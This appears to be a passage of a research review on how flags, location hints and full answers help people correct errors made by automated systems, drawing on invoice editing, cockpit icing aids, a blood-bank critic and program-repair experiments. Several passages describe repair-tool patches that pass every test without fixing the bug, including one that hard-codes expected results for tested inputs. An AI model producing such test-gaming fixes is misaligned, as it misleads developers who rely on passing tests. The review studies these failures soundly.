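# Hints or full answers: how feedback helps people correct errors in automated decision support

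## What a person needs in order to correct an automated error

Automated decision support is software that produces a value, a text, a label or a recommendation for a person to check before anyone acts on it. These programs read invoices into accounting systems, alert pilots to engine trouble, suggest diagnoses to doctors and draft text for translators. All of them make mistakes, which the person checking is supposed to catch. The same software or a second program often helps that person by providing anything from a bare warning to a finished correction. A finished correction saves most of the work that a warning leaves to the person, but it can itself be wrong, so someone has to check it too.

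The *automated output* is what the system produced and the person must check. The *aid* is whatever gives the person feedback on that output, whether a separate checker or the system itself.

### Four steps and one invoice

Suppose accounting software scans an invoice and records 12 items at $45 each, for a total of $504. Twelve times 45 is 540, so at least one of these numbers is wrong. The printed price is $42. The software misread one digit of the price but got the quantity and the total right.

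To correct a wrong record, a clerk has to notice that it is wrong, find the wrong number, work out the right value, and enter it. People can fail at any of these steps even after completing the earlier ones. The clerk may notice that the sum is off but blame the total when the price is wrong, or identify the price as the error but misread a smudged digit when working out the right value. People also sometimes know the right value but leave the wrong one in place.

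Statistical agencies, which clean large volumes of survey data, build the middle steps of this sequence into their software as separate stages. Kim, Cox and colleagues (2014), in *Simultaneous Edit-Imputation for Continuous Microdata*, describe the usual arrangement, in which one stage identifies which fields of a faulty record are wrong and another fills in plausible new values. Even their simplest case shows why the first stage is needed. If two numbers should add up to a third but don't, any one of the three, any pair, or all of them may be wrong.

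The invoice has the same structure, with multiplication in place of addition. Changing any one of three numbers would make it consistent: the total to $540, the price to $42, or the quantity to 11.2. The last can be ruled out because chairs are sold whole, but arithmetic alone doesn't show which of the other two is right. Most automatic systems follow the principle Fellegi and Holt proposed in 1976, to change as few fields as possible, which gives a tie here. Kim and colleagues give the example of a survey record of a pregnant man aged 40. Under the rule, changing the sex and changing the pregnancy status are equally good repairs, although the second is far more plausible. Agencies break these ties with rules of thumb, such as changing the field that has more often been wrong elsewhere.

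Suppose the invoice software breaks the tie by assuming the price is correct, and changes the total from $504 to $540. The record now passes every check, and the change looks like the correction of a typo because the two totals differ only by two swapped digits. But $504 was correct, so the company overpays its supplier by $36. The contradiction in the original record might have led someone to check the paper invoice, but the software removed it and left the error in place. This is a common hazard. According to Kim and colleagues, automatic editing systems at the US Census Bureau, Statistics Canada and Statistics Netherlands treat a record that passes all its checks as true. Programmers encounter the same problem when a patch passes every test but is still wrong.

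Staff at Statistics Netherlands edited the same business data by hand and by algorithm, and *A generalized Fellegi-Holt paradigm for automatic error localization* describes systematic differences between the results. For example, the human editors sometimes swapped the values of a cost item and its matching revenue item, presumably because they recognised that a respondent had filled in the wrong boxes. An algorithm that looks for the smallest change has no basis for making that swap. The comparison does not show which version was right, since agencies usually just take the manual one as the standard.

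### From flag to full answer

The forms of feedback differ in how many of the four steps they take over. The examples below show each form applied to the misread price, assuming for now that the aid is right.

| Form of feedback | What the clerk sees | Steps the aid does | Steps left to the clerk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag | "This invoice may contain an error" | Noticing | Finding, working out, entering |
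| Named check | "Quantity times price does not equal total" | Noticing; narrows the search to three fields | Most of finding, working out, entering |
| Location hint | The price field in red | Noticing, finding | Working out, entering |
| Evidence | The price field beside a picture of the printed price | Noticing, finding; supplies what the clerk needs for working out | Reading the value, entering |
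| Full answer | "Price should be $42" | Noticing, finding, working out | Accepting or typing the value |

An automatic fix goes one row further and enters the value as well, with no person involved.

The comparison in the table changes once the aid can be wrong. Suppose a location hint marks the total instead of the price. To use the hint, the clerk has to look at the paper, and on seeing $504 in both places, learns that the hint was mistaken. With a wrong full answer, the clerk can accept $540 with a click, and can catch the mistake only by opening the paper invoice, which is the work the answer was meant to save.

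Whether people check an automated answer seems to depend a good deal on how much effort checking takes. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) argue in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* that people weigh this effort against the ease of accepting the answer, and sometimes skip the check when it takes about as much effort as the whole task. They tested this in five experiments with 731 people who solved mazes with a simulated AI. On easy mazes, explanations made no difference to how often people accepted wrong advice. On hard mazes, where reading the explanation was much easier than solving the maze, people who got one accepted less wrong advice than people who saw only the AI's answer. Paying people more for accuracy also reduced how often they accepted wrong advice. This reasoning suggests that a full answer is safer when it comes with an easy way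 to check it, such as a picture of the printed price next to "$42".

A hint helps only if the person can finish the remaining steps. If the scan is illegible and the paper original is gone, a red box around the price doesn't help the clerk correct it, but a full answer drawn from the supplier's price list does. Whether a hint or a full answer is better therefore depends largely on which of the four steps the person can do better than the aid.

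### Automation bias

Unlike the clerk described so far, people working with automation often don't read and weigh every message. *Automation bias* is the tendency to let automated advice replace one's own checking. Kathleen Mosier, Linda Skitka and colleagues studied it in flight simulators in the 1990s and distinguished two errors that result from it. An *omission error* is missing a problem because the automation did not point it out, as when a clerk approves the repaired $540 invoice because no warning is showing. A *commission error* is following automated advice that is wrong, as when a clerk accepts the suggestion "change total to $540".

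Skitka's *Automation*, a final report to NASA, describes an experiment that measured both. Eighty students flew a simplified simulator. They kept a moving target centred with a joystick, watched gauges, and pressed a button whenever their aircraft passed a point on a map. Half had a monitoring aid that announced events and recommended what to do. The experimenters warned these students that the aid could fail and told them that the gauges and map were always right. The aid missed six of the 100 events and gave a wrong instruction on another six.

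On average, students with the aid missed 2.44 of the six events it did not announce, while students without it missed 0.18 of the same six. Those with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of its six wrong instructions, even though the correct reading was on the same screen. They guessed on average that the aid announced about 81% of events, when the true figure was 94%, so they did not follow it out of a high opinion of it.

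The aid was still a success by total score, with 88.67 correct responses in the group that had it and 83.68 in the group that didn't. The group with the aid gave about eleven more correct responses on the 88 events that the aid handled properly. On the twelve events where it failed, subtraction gives about 5.6 correct responses with the aid and 11.8 without, a loss that the totals alone don't show.

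Skitka's group then tested remedies with 144 students working alone or in pairs. Adding a second crew member made no difference, nor did ordering students to verify every instruction or displaying the word "Verify" beside each one. The last result is not very surprising, because a prompt that appears with every instruction, right or wrong, doesn't show which one to doubt. Teaching students about omission and commission errors helped somewhat. On average, those students followed 2.59 of the six wrong instructions, compared with 3.84 after ordinary training, but they overlooked unannounced events as often as the other students.

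*Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010), a review of this literature, concluded that automation bias affects both experts and novices, in teams and individually, and that training and instructions do not prevent it. Skitka's training result is consistent with this if "prevent" means "eliminate", since the trained students still followed more than two in five of the wrong instructions. For newer systems, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites evidence of automation bias in AI-assisted decisions, including medical diagnosis, and adds that its size appears to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are for the result.

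### Two rates instead of one

Research on AI advice describes much the same behaviour in terms of reliance. *Over-reliance* is accepting advice when it is wrong, and *under-reliance* is rejecting it when it is right. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed how researchers measure the two. The review narrowed 729 search results to only 22 studies with an objective measure, and 20 of those used novices, so they provide little evidence about professional checkers.

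For errors that somebody has to repair, reliance is still a little too coarse. A clerk who rejects the $45 and types $47 has not over-relied on anything, and the invoice is still wrong. The *correction rate* is the share of wrong automated outputs that the person puts right. Its counterpart is the share of correct outputs that the person spoils. Write *a* for the share of outputs that are right before anyone checks them, *c* for the correction rate and *s* for the spoiling rate. Then

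final accuracy = *a*(1 − *s*) + (1 − *a*)*c*

Suppose software reads 900 of 1,000 invoices correctly. One team of clerks corrects half of the 100 errors and spoils no correct records, so it ends with 950 correct invoices. Another team corrects 95 of the errors but spoils 45 of the correct records (5%), so it also ends with 950. The first team needs help noticing errors, but the second needs to be interrupted less often, and an aid that raised more warnings would probably make its results worse.

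Knowing how often people follow the advice does not solve the problem either. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) gives the example of a system that is right two-thirds of the time and whose advice people follow two-thirds of the time. Their accuracy is 100% if the advice they reject is all wrong, and 33.3% if it is all correct.

Real data fall between these extremes. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026), 240 people judged used-car prices with an AI that was right on 75% of trials. They overrode about 39% of its wrong advice and about 28% of its right advice, so they could tell the two apart to some degree. But because right advice was three times as common, they rejected roughly twice as many good recommendations as bad ones (20.8% of all trials against 9.7%). Some people could also see when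 the AI's separate assessments of the photographs and the specifications agreed. Seeing agreement made them follow the advice more, although the researchers had arranged the trials so that agreement did not predict whether the advice was right.

*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) recommends reporting missed errors and needless corrections separately, and some recent work does so. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) had people review AI-written plans and drafts. They counted both the faulty outputs in which reviewers missed the errors and the error-free outputs that reviewers corrected needlessly. A needless correction may be harmless in a letter, but it is usually harmful on an invoice.

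### What educational research can lend

Educational researchers have established terms for hints, answers and other kinds of feedback. Schwerter, Wortha and Gerjets (2022) distinguish three types in *E-learning with multiple-try-feedback*. *Knowledge of response* tells learners only whether their answer is right or wrong. *Knowledge of the correct response* also gives the solution. *Elaborated feedback* adds something else, such as a hint or a similar worked example.

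The first type corresponds to a flag and the second to a full answer. The third, elaborated feedback, is harder to place. According to the finer list in *Focus on Formative Feedback* (Shute, 2008), it explains why a response was right or wrong, and may or may not include the correct answer. An experiment in which elaborated feedback beats the correct response therefore does not necessarily show that a hint beats an answer. This matters for interpreting *Effects of feedback in a computer-based learning environment on students’ learning outcomes* (2015), a meta-analysis of 40 studies that compares the three types by how much students learned. Shute's list also includes "error flagging", which marks the place of a mistake without giving the answer. In the terms used above, that is a location hint, not a flag.

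Few experiments in either field isolate the choice between a hint and an answer. Shute cites researchers who complained in 1989 that very few studies had systematically compared styles of feedback on errors, and that the results were inconclusive. Studies of AI advice often show every participant a recommendation and vary what accompanies it. Mishra and colleagues used this design, so no one in their experiment had to work from a hint alone.

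Classroom feedback also differs from automated decision support in several ways. Students correct their own recent mistakes and may still believe the reasoning behind them, whereas the clerk is correcting a machine's mistake, with no reason to defend it and no memory of how the number was produced. A tutoring program also normally has the right answer, while the invoice software only has a guess, and nobody can make a commission error in an experiment where every full answer is correct. The right time to measure results may differ too. Schwerter and colleagues tested their students again a week later because teachers want to know what students can do without help. An accounts department mostly wants the current invoice paid correctly, although it may care about the clerk's skill when the aid is down.

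## Early tests in the cockpit and the blood bank

Two early lines of research varied how much help an aid gave trained professionals. One tested pilots flying in icing conditions with an aid that either described the problem or told them what to do about it. The other tested laboratory staff identifying antibodies in blood. The staff solved each case themselves while software pointed out their mistakes.

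### Ice on the wing or on the tail

Ice on an aircraft can cause a stall, in which a wing suddenly loses much of its lift. The right response depends on where the ice is. If the main wings stall, the pilot lowers the nose and adds power. If the tailplane (the small horizontal wing at the back) stalls, the nose drops by itself, and the pilot has to pull it up and retract the flaps. A pilot who confuses the two stalls does nearly the opposite of what would help.

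Telling them apart is hard. *Smart Icing Systems for Aircraft Icing Safety* (Bragg, Basar and colleagues, 2002) describes a research programme to develop an aid that detects ice from its effects on how the aircraft flies. Of the 386 regional airline pilots who answered the programme's survey, 93% relied mainly on sight to detect ice, although pilots often cannot see the tailplane.

In 2001, Nadine Sarter, who worked on the programme, and Schroeder published a test of two versions of the aid. They randomly assigned 27 commercial pilots to three groups of nine. One group had no aid, one had a *status display*, which showed where the ice was, and one had a *command display*, which showed what to do about it. Each pilot flew 20 landing approaches in a simulator, eight with ice on the wings, eight with ice on the tailplane and four with no ice. The aid was right 70% of the time. The simulator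 also reproduced the shaking of an iced aircraft, which gave pilots some evidence independent of the aid.

Pilots did better with either display than without an aid when the display was accurate, and worse when it was inaccurate. Inaccurate information did more harm with the command display, and more harm in the kind of icing that pilots were less familiar with. Bragg and colleagues report that pilots stalled 30% of the time without an aid and, for the two displays combined, 18% with accurate information and 89% with inaccurate information.

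If these rates are accurate, an aid that is right 70% of the time leads to a stall on about 39% of approaches (0.7 × 18 + 0.3 × 89), so pilots would be better off without it. By the same arithmetic, the aid would have to be right about 83% of the time to match unaided flying. Both figures are rough, because the published chart omits the number of approaches and pilots might well check a more reliable aid less. Skitka's students did score higher overall with an imperfect aid, but each mistake affected only one response, while a mistake about ice can lead a pilot to attempt the wrong recovery.

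Pilots who followed wrong advice usually did so even though the shaking was evidence against it, according to Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*. One plausible reason this happens more with an instruction than with a description is that pilots can compare a description, such as "ice on the tailplane", directly with how the aircraft feels. To check an instruction such as "retract the flaps", they first have to work out what kind of ice would call for that action, and then ask whether the shaking fits. Pilots using the status display also have to think about the ice to choose a response, while those using the command display can act without thinking about it.

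The status display gives a full answer about what is wrong but only a hint about what to do. A pilot who knows both recovery procedures can get from the ice's location to an action in one step, which may be why the status display also did harm when it was wrong. It is also a little unclear what the command display showed. Manzey and colleagues describe it as showing the icing condition along with the recommended response, while Bragg and colleagues mention only the response. If Manzey and colleagues are right, the experiment compared a diagnosis with a diagnosis plus an instruction.

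Sarter and Schroeder concluded that status displays may be better in high-risk work unless the aid is perfectly reliable. Bragg and colleagues suggest a command display for urgent problems such as a stall, even at the risk of some wrong actions, and a status display when there is more time or when a wrong action would have very severe consequences. This advice doesn't settle which display to use for an icing stall, the case that prompted it, because an icing stall is both urgent and dangerous to mishandle.

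The aid in this experiment warned of a hazard outside the software, rather than checking another system's output as an invoice checker does. When the aid was wrong, its own advice was the output that needed correcting, but the pilots got no indication of this. In a follow-up experiment, *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids* (McGuirl and Sarter, 2006), 30 instructor pilots each flew 28 approaches with a similar icing aid. Half knew only how reliable the aid was overall. The other half also saw a continually updated display of the system's confidence, which gave them some indication of when its advice might be wrong.

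Pilots with the updated information had significantly fewer stalls. They were also more likely to reverse their first response when it wasn't working, which is the closest these experiments come to correcting an automated error. A low confidence reading works much like a flag but, unlike the constant "Verify" label in Skitka's experiment, it marks particular advice as doubtful. McGuirl and Sarter did not compare the confidence display with an aid that supplied the right action, so their result supports using flags but does not show whether they work better than full answers.

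### Degrees of automation

Automation researchers place status and command displays on a longer scale. In the scheme that Manzey and colleagues use, automation can support four stages of a task: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. The *degree of automation* rises when an aid supports later stages or does more of the work within a stage. An alarm that identifies the fault has a higher degree than a general alarm, and one that also recommends a response has a higher degree still. In the invoice example, the scale would run from a flag to a full answer to an automatic fix.

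A common prediction, called the lumberjack effect, is that a higher degree of automation helps more while the automation works and hurts more when it fails. The name comes from the saying that the higher trees are, the farther they fall. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues defend the prediction in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*. Its main support is a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments by a team that included several of the same researchers. As the degree of automation rose, routine performance tended to improve (average rank correlation 0.51, on a scale from −1 to 1) and performance after a failure tended to worsen (−0.34). Both tendencies were stronger in the experiments that compared support for analysis with support for choosing an action, which is roughly the step from a status display to a command display.

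The second correlation has limited relevance to wrong answers because "failure" meant a complete breakdown, after which people had to do the job by hand. A clerk looking at a wrong price is not in that position. The meta-analysis counted mistakes such as following wrong advice under a separate measure of how well people understood the situation. That measure also fell as automation rose, but the results varied considerably between studies. Sarter and Schroeder's experiment contributed only to the routine figure, so its result for inaccurate advice is not part of the −0.34.

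Experiments on wrong advice disagree. Manzey and colleagues cite a 2007 experiment on military command decisions by Rovira and others, in which wrong advice reduced accuracy most when the aid recommended a specific best decision, much as in the cockpit. They also cite a 2002 experiment by Lorenz and others, in which one aid carried out repairs itself unless the operator vetoed them. People using that aid spent more time checking its diagnoses than people using an aid that only recommended repairs, and they managed better when the automation later broke down. The reason for the difference is uncertain, because the fixed time for a veto may have affected how people used their time.

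In their first experiment, Manzey and colleagues expected higher degrees of automation to produce more automation bias. They had 56 engineering students supervise a simulated life-support system for a space capsule. Some worked without an aid, and the others had one of three aids. All three aids diagnosed each fault. The second also listed repairs, and the third carried out the repairs once the student agreed. To check most diagnoses, a student had to open two to four readings, each of which stayed visible for ten seconds.

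The aids improved performance and reduced the students' sense of workload, though how much depended on the degree of automation. Only the most automated aid caused trouble when students had to return to manual control. But automation bias appeared with all three aids, since each supplied a diagnosis that students might accept even when it was wrong. Leaving the repairs to the student did little to protect against that error, because the wrong diagnosis came before the repairs.

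Their second experiment looked at why people follow a wrong diagnosis. Some had not opened all the readings they needed. Others saw a reading that contradicted the aid's diagnosis and discounted it, and some apparently looked at the reading without taking it in. Putting evidence next to an answer, such as a picture of the printed price beside "$42", mainly helps people who would not otherwise look at it. It may do much less for someone who looks and still accepts the software's answer.

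*Deciphering Automation Transparency* (2025) found that people examined additional information more closely when they had no recommendation, but the information improved their performance only when a recommendation came with it. Without a recommendation, people may put more effort into the raw evidence and still not know what to conclude from it.

Researchers disagree about how far these findings apply to experts. Jamieson and Skraaning, in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, point out that only four of the 18 experiments in the meta-analysis used anyone other than students, and one of those four gave military personnel a task outside their expertise. Among the four, only the icing experiment showed routine performance improving with the degree of automation, while an experiment with air traffic controllers found no relation on any measure. Jamieson and Skraaning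 accept that the model may make useful predictions for simple tasks but see little evidence for it in complex work.

Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, tested expert operators in a full simulator of a nuclear power plant and report that the predicted trade-off did not appear. Wickens and colleagues replied that the experiment was not a proper test of it. The plant study is a reason not to treat the trade-off as a law, but it is weak evidence about wrong advice. The icing experiment is more direct evidence about professionals facing wrong advice, although it had only nine pilots in each group.

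### A critic in the blood bank

The aids described so far all gave people something to accept or reject. Software can instead comment on a person's own work. Irandoust (2006), in *Critiquing systems for decision support*, calls such programs *critiquing systems*, or critics. Researchers now also use "critic" for AI models that comment on the output of other models. An ordinary expert system takes in a problem and produces its own solution, whereas a critic also takes in the user's solution, which may be only partly finished, and comments on it.

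Some critics work out their own answer and compare it with the user's. Others check the user's work against rules, so they can find mistakes without knowing the answer. For example, a program can check an invoice by multiplying the quantity by the price. This is why Irandoust recommends critics for problems that are too open-ended for software to hold all the relevant knowledge. They also suit people who are unwilling to hand over the decision, or who would otherwise have to judge a solution they had no part in and may not fully understand.

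One of the better-tested critics was for blood banks. Before a transfusion, a laboratory has to find out whether the patient's blood contains antibodies that would attack the donor's red cells. A technologist mixes the patient's serum with several test cells and consults a chart of the antigens (surface markers) that each cell carries. If a cell carrying a certain antigen does not react, the patient probably lacks the matching antibody, and the technologist can rule it out. The technologist then orders further tests to narrow down which antibodies are present. Patients can have more than one antibody, and some antibodies react only weakly or only under certain conditions.

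The Antibody Identification Assistant (AIDA) let technologists work through a case on screen and monitored their reasoning for errors. *The use of computers in teaching clinical laboratory science* (Miller, Smith and colleagues, 1993) describes a related program for students that uses this kind of monitoring. The student marks each antibody on the chart as ruled out, unlikely, possible, likely or confirmed, and the program compares these marks with a model of how an expert would reason.

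Suppose a student rules out an antibody called anti-s because a certain test cell did not react. The cell carries both the s antigen and its alternative form, S. Such cells can react weakly or not at all even when anti-s is present, so ruling it out is risky. The program immediately explains this and identifies the cell. It also checks whether the student's final answer is plausible, given how common that combination of antibodies is and whether it would produce the observed reactions. An expert in the field called implausible answers "unicorns" and advised students who arrived at one to go back and check more closely.

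The message about anti-s is both a named check and a location hint. Like the icing status display, it fully answers a small question and gives a hint about a larger one. The student learns how to fix that step, which is to stop treating anti-s as ruled out, but still has to work out which antibodies the patient has.

In *The antibody identification assistant (AIDA)*, Guerlain, Smith and colleagues (1995) compared technologists who used the critic with technologists who had no decision support. Each group solved four cases, and the group with the critic misdiagnosed significantly fewer (p < 0.000005), although the p-value doesn't show how large the difference was.

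The software's knowledge was not fully adequate for one of the four cases. The group with the critic tended to do better on this case too, but Guerlain and colleagues report only a trend. They contrast this with partly automated systems, where people often fail to recover from the software's faulty reasoning. They attribute the difference to users of a critic doing the task themselves, so that the software can catch errors in the technologist's reasoning and the technologist has a basis for judging the software's comments. The small advantage on this case fits that explanation, but a trend on one case is too weak to establish it.

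The comparison group had no aid, so the result shows only that criticism is better than nothing. It doesn't show whether technologists would have done even better if the software had given them the answer, at least on the cases it could handle. The technologists were also correcting their own errors, so they could go back to the step that went wrong, which a clerk correcting a machine's misreading cannot do.

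The same group had already run a pilot study that comes closer to comparing hints with answers. Guerlain, Smith and colleagues (2020) tested 32 certified technologists with two versions of the software in *Dealing with brittleness in the design of expert systems for immunohematology*, which the journal put online long after the work was done. One version completed parts of the analysis whenever the technologist asked. The other left the whole analysis to the technologist and commented along the way. "Brittleness" means that expert systems can fail badly on cases their designers did not foresee.

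The version that completed parts of the analysis led to 29% more errors than the critic, the version that commented (129 errors for every 100). The first version gave full answers for the steps it completed, so the result favours feedback that leaves the work to the person. But the two versions also differed in who went first. Technologists with the critic had always formed a view before the software commented, while those with the other version could see its result before thinking the step through. Either difference could account for the extra errors.

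To separate the two explanations, an experiment would have to let everyone do the step first and then give some people a comment and others the correct result. But a critic that waits for the person to do the work gives up most of the time that automation saves. Miller and colleagues found that students usually took 5 to 20 minutes to solve a case, and they would still spend nearly all of that time with such a critic.

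## Debugging: failed tests, fault locations and suggested patches

Programmers routinely work with named checks, location hints and full answers. A *test* runs part of a program and compares the result with what it should be, so a failing test shows which requirement the code does not meet. A pointer to the faulty line is a location hint, and a *patch*, a ready-made change to the code, is a full answer. Three experiments compared patches written by software with weaker kinds of help, which makes debugging the closest match to the choice between a hint and an answer. Like the clerk with the misread invoice, the participants were correcting someone else's mistakes, in this case those of human programmers.

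The patches came from automated repair tools, most of which try many small changes to the code and keep those that make every test pass. Tests cover only some of the situations in which a program will run, so a patch can pass all of them and still be wrong. *Do AI models help produce verified bug fixes?* (Huang, Mustafin and colleagues, 2025) describes an extreme case in which a patch produces the expected result for the tested inputs and leaves the program's behavior unchanged for all others.

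### A method name, a good patch or a poor one

In *Automatically Generated Patches as Debugging Aids*, Tao, Kim and colleagues (2014) gave five real bugs from two open-source Java projects to 95 people: 44 graduate students, 28 software engineers and 23 people recruited through a crowdsourcing site. For each bug, a participant received either the name of the method (the block of code) containing it, a high-quality patch, or a low-quality patch. Everyone also had the bug report and the project's tests, including the ones that failed. The experiment compared a location hint with a full answer for people who already had failing tests to work from.

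All ten patches passed every test. The quality labels came from an earlier survey in which 85 developers and students ranked how acceptable the patches were. "High-quality" therefore meant the better of two patches for the same bug. According to *Characterizing Developer Use of Automatically Generated Patches* (Cambronero, Shen and colleagues, 2019), the better patch was correct for only three of the five bugs.

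Tao and colleagues counted a fix as correct only if it passed the tests and behaved like the project developers' own fix. Of the fixes people submitted, 52 of 109 (48%) were correct with the method name, 82 of 116 (71%) with a good patch and 37 of 112 (33%) with a poor one. The gain from good patches was statistically significant, but the loss from poor ones was not (p = 0.09). These percentages leave out people who skipped a bug or gave up on it, so they are higher than the correction rate would be.

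The type of help had no significant effect on time. People took 14.7 minutes on average with a good patch, 16.3 with a poor one and 17.3 with the method name. The researchers take this as a sign that participants did not simply paste the patch in, which would have taken seconds. The instructions may have contributed, because they warned people that the patches might not work, required a justification for each fix, and mentioned extra tests that the researchers were supposedly holding back. A programmer at work usually has less reason to be careful, so poor patches could do more harm there.

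Results differed widely between bugs, which the averages don't show. The hardest bug was a missing condition five lines above the point where the program crashed. With the good patch, 70% of the submitted fixes were correct, but nobody with the method name or the poor patch fixed it. The easiest bug was a crash on an empty value, which programmers usually prevent with a one-line check. On that bug, people with only the method name did better than either group with a patch. The method name seems to have been enough when people could work out the fix themselves, but almost no help otherwise.

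One of the poor patches, which deleted the contents of the loop it was supposed to repair, did no measurable harm, possibly because it looked too crude to trust. Experience only partly protected participants against poor patches. Among those with more Java experience than average, 60% of fixes were correct with the method name and 45% with a poor patch.

### Silent and visible failures

A decade later, Eladawy, Le Goues and Brun (2024), in *Automated Program Repair, What Is It Good For?*, ran a similar experiment with newer tools and a stricter definition of a bad patch. Forty computer science students each tried to fix four bugs from a set of nine real bugs in Java projects, with about 30 minutes for each. Each student had only the project's tests for one bug, and also had a patch for the other three. The patch was either a correct one from the project's developers, a correct one from a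 repair tool, or a *deceptive* one, meaning a repair tool's patch that passed all the project's tests but did not properly fix the bug.

The researchers told students that a patch might not help and that passing the tests did not prove a bug was fixed, but did not tell them which kind of patch they had. Students with only the tests still had some hint of the bug's location, because the failing tests quickly led them to the relevant method.

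| Help | Correct fix | Wrong fix that passes all tests | Fix that fails a test | No fix submitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests only | 15 | 6 | 4 | 15 |
| Tests and deceptive patch | 8 | 27 | 2 | 3 |
| Tests and correct generated patch | 44 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Tests and correct developer patch | 39 | 4 | 0 | 1 |

The rows add up to 169 attempts, although there were only 160. For one bug, the tool's correct patch was identical to the developers', so the researchers counted nine attempts in both rows.

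Eladawy and colleagues found that a correct generated patch raised the share of correct fixes from 38% to 98%. They report this as a 14,000% increase in debugging success, but that figure is a ratio of odds from a statistical model. Deceptive patches lowered the share to 20%, though the evidence for that drop is weaker (p = 0.06 in one model and 0.08 in another).

People failed moderately more often with a deceptive patch (32 of 40 attempts) than with tests only (25). The larger difference was in how they failed. A failure is *visible* if the person submits nothing or submits a fix that fails a check, and *silent* if the wrong fix passes every available check. Silent failures made up 6 of the 25 failures with tests only and 27 of the 32 with a deceptive patch.

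People who get only a hint and can't work out the fix usually have nothing to submit. That failure is visible, so the bug stays on someone's list. A full answer gives them something to submit whether or not they have understood the problem. If that patch fails silently, the team has good reason to think the bug is gone, as the accounts department did once the wrong total had made the invoice consistent.

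Many students suspected that something was wrong with the deceptive patches. They rated them 6.05 out of 10 for quality on average, against 8.75 for the correct generated patches, and one reported a "suspicion that the patch was not correct". But they still had to find a better fix themselves, and the deceptive patch may have made that harder, because every test now passed and no failing test pointed to the remaining fault. More experienced programmers were no better at telling the deceptive patches from the correct ones.

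The students also had to explain the cause of each bug. They failed to show they understood it in 27 of 89 cases with a correct patch and 30 of 40 with a deceptive one. In about three-quarters of those cases they submitted the suggested patch anyway, whether it was right or wrong. Deceptive patches did not save significant time. Students took an average of 23.5 minutes with a deceptive patch, 24.9 with tests only and 19.6 with a correct generated patch. They still rated their likelihood of using such a tool 9 out of 10.

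### One correct patch among five

In both of these experiments, a participant saw at most one patch. Cambronero and colleagues let some participants choose among several. Twelve doctoral students at MIT, all with programming experience, each worked on two bugs in C programs. Half received the exact line that contained the bug, and the other half received five patches that all changed that line and passed the tests, though only one was correct.

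Both groups had the same information about where the bug was, so this design isolates the value of a full answer better than Tao and colleagues' design, in which the patches also narrowed the location from a method to particular lines. The two groups submitted roughly the same number of correct fixes in about the same time, although the researchers had expected the patches to help.

Of the 12 submissions from the group given patches, seven were unchanged supplied patches, one was a modified patch, and four were the participants' own work. Most of the patches they chose were wrong. In five cases, the participant stopped after finding a patch that passed the tests, although the researchers had repeatedly explained that all five supplied patches would pass and that none was guaranteed to be correct.

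Screen recordings give some idea of why. Participants spent only 21% of their time looking at the patches and most of the rest trying to understand the program. They spent only about 3% on patches that made large changes, including the correct patch for one of the bugs. The experiment had twelve participants, so it can't rule out a benefit from the patches. But the recordings suggest that choosing between finished answers requires much of the same understanding as writing one.

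Professionals also find this judgment hard. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (Wu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which 35 professional developers assessed 189 patches, with five developers per patch. All five agreed on only 118 patches.

### Break-even reliability

A right answer helps more than a hint, and a wrong one probably helps less. Which form of aid produces more correct fixes overall therefore depends on how often the answers are right. Let *h* be the share of bugs that people fix correctly with a hint, *c* the share they fix with a right answer, and *w* the share they fix with a wrong one. If a proportion *p* of the answers is right, people who get answers will fix a share

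*pc* + (1 − *p*)*w*

of the bugs. This is greater than *h* when

*p* > (*h* − *w*) / (*c* − *w*)

The right-hand side is the *break-even reliability*, the share of answers that must be right before answers beat hints on accuracy.

In the experiment by Tao and colleagues, *h* is 0.477, *c* is 0.707 and *w* is 0.330, which gives a break-even reliability of about 39%. In the one by Eladawy and colleagues, the values are 0.375, 0.978 and 0.200, which give 22.5%. In the second experiment, a right patch raised the share of correct fixes by about 60 percentage points and a wrong patch lowered it by only 17.5, so the tool could be wrong most of the time and still increase the share of correct fixes overall. Someone who picked at random from the five patches that Cambronero and colleagues supplied would have a 20% chance of getting the right one. That is just under the 22.5% threshold and well under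 the 39% one, which is consistent with the lack of any visible benefit, though with so few participants it may be a coincidence.

These percentages are rough. Neither experiment found a statistically significant disadvantage of wrong patches compared with hints, and if wrong patches were no worse, the break-even reliability would be zero. Also, some of the high-quality patches in the first experiment were incorrect, so 71% probably understates how well people do with a correct patch, and 39% may be somewhat too high.

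The formula also assumes that hints are always right, as they were in these experiments. Real fault-location tools make mistakes, and even accurate locations may not help. Eladawy and colleagues cite earlier user studies in which the output of such tools did not help non-experts fix bugs faster. When hints are less useful, *h* falls and answers outperform hints more easily.

A further assumption is that people spot wrong answers as well as they did in the experiment. If they could recognise every wrong patch immediately and go back to the hint, *w* would equal *h*, and full answers would do at least as well as hints at any reliability. With a tool that is nearly always right, people are more likely to miss wrong patches, because they may stop checking. If they never recovered from a wrong patch, *w* would be zero and the break-even reliability would rise to *h*/*c*, which is 38% for Eladawy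 and colleagues and 67% for Tao and colleagues.

The assumption that matters most is probably that all errors cost the same. A silent failure in a payment system can be far worse than a bug that everyone knows is still open. Suppose a visible failure costs 1 unit and a silent failure costs *k*. From the counts in the table above, the average cost per bug is 0.475 + 0.15*k* with tests only, 0.125 + 0.675*k* with a deceptive patch, and about 0.02 with a correct generated patch. Setting the average cost of using patches equal to the cost of using tests alone gives these thresholds:

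| Cost of a silent failure | Share of patches that must be right |
|---|---|
| Same as a visible failure | 22.5% |
| Twice as much | 48% |
| Five times as much | 65% |
| Only silent failures matter | 78% |

So a tool that is right half the time would be well worth using if every unfixed bug were equally bad, but a poor choice if silent failures were five times as bad as the others. Counting the time a correct patch saves, about five minutes per bug in this experiment, would lower the thresholds a little.

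### How often suggested patches are right

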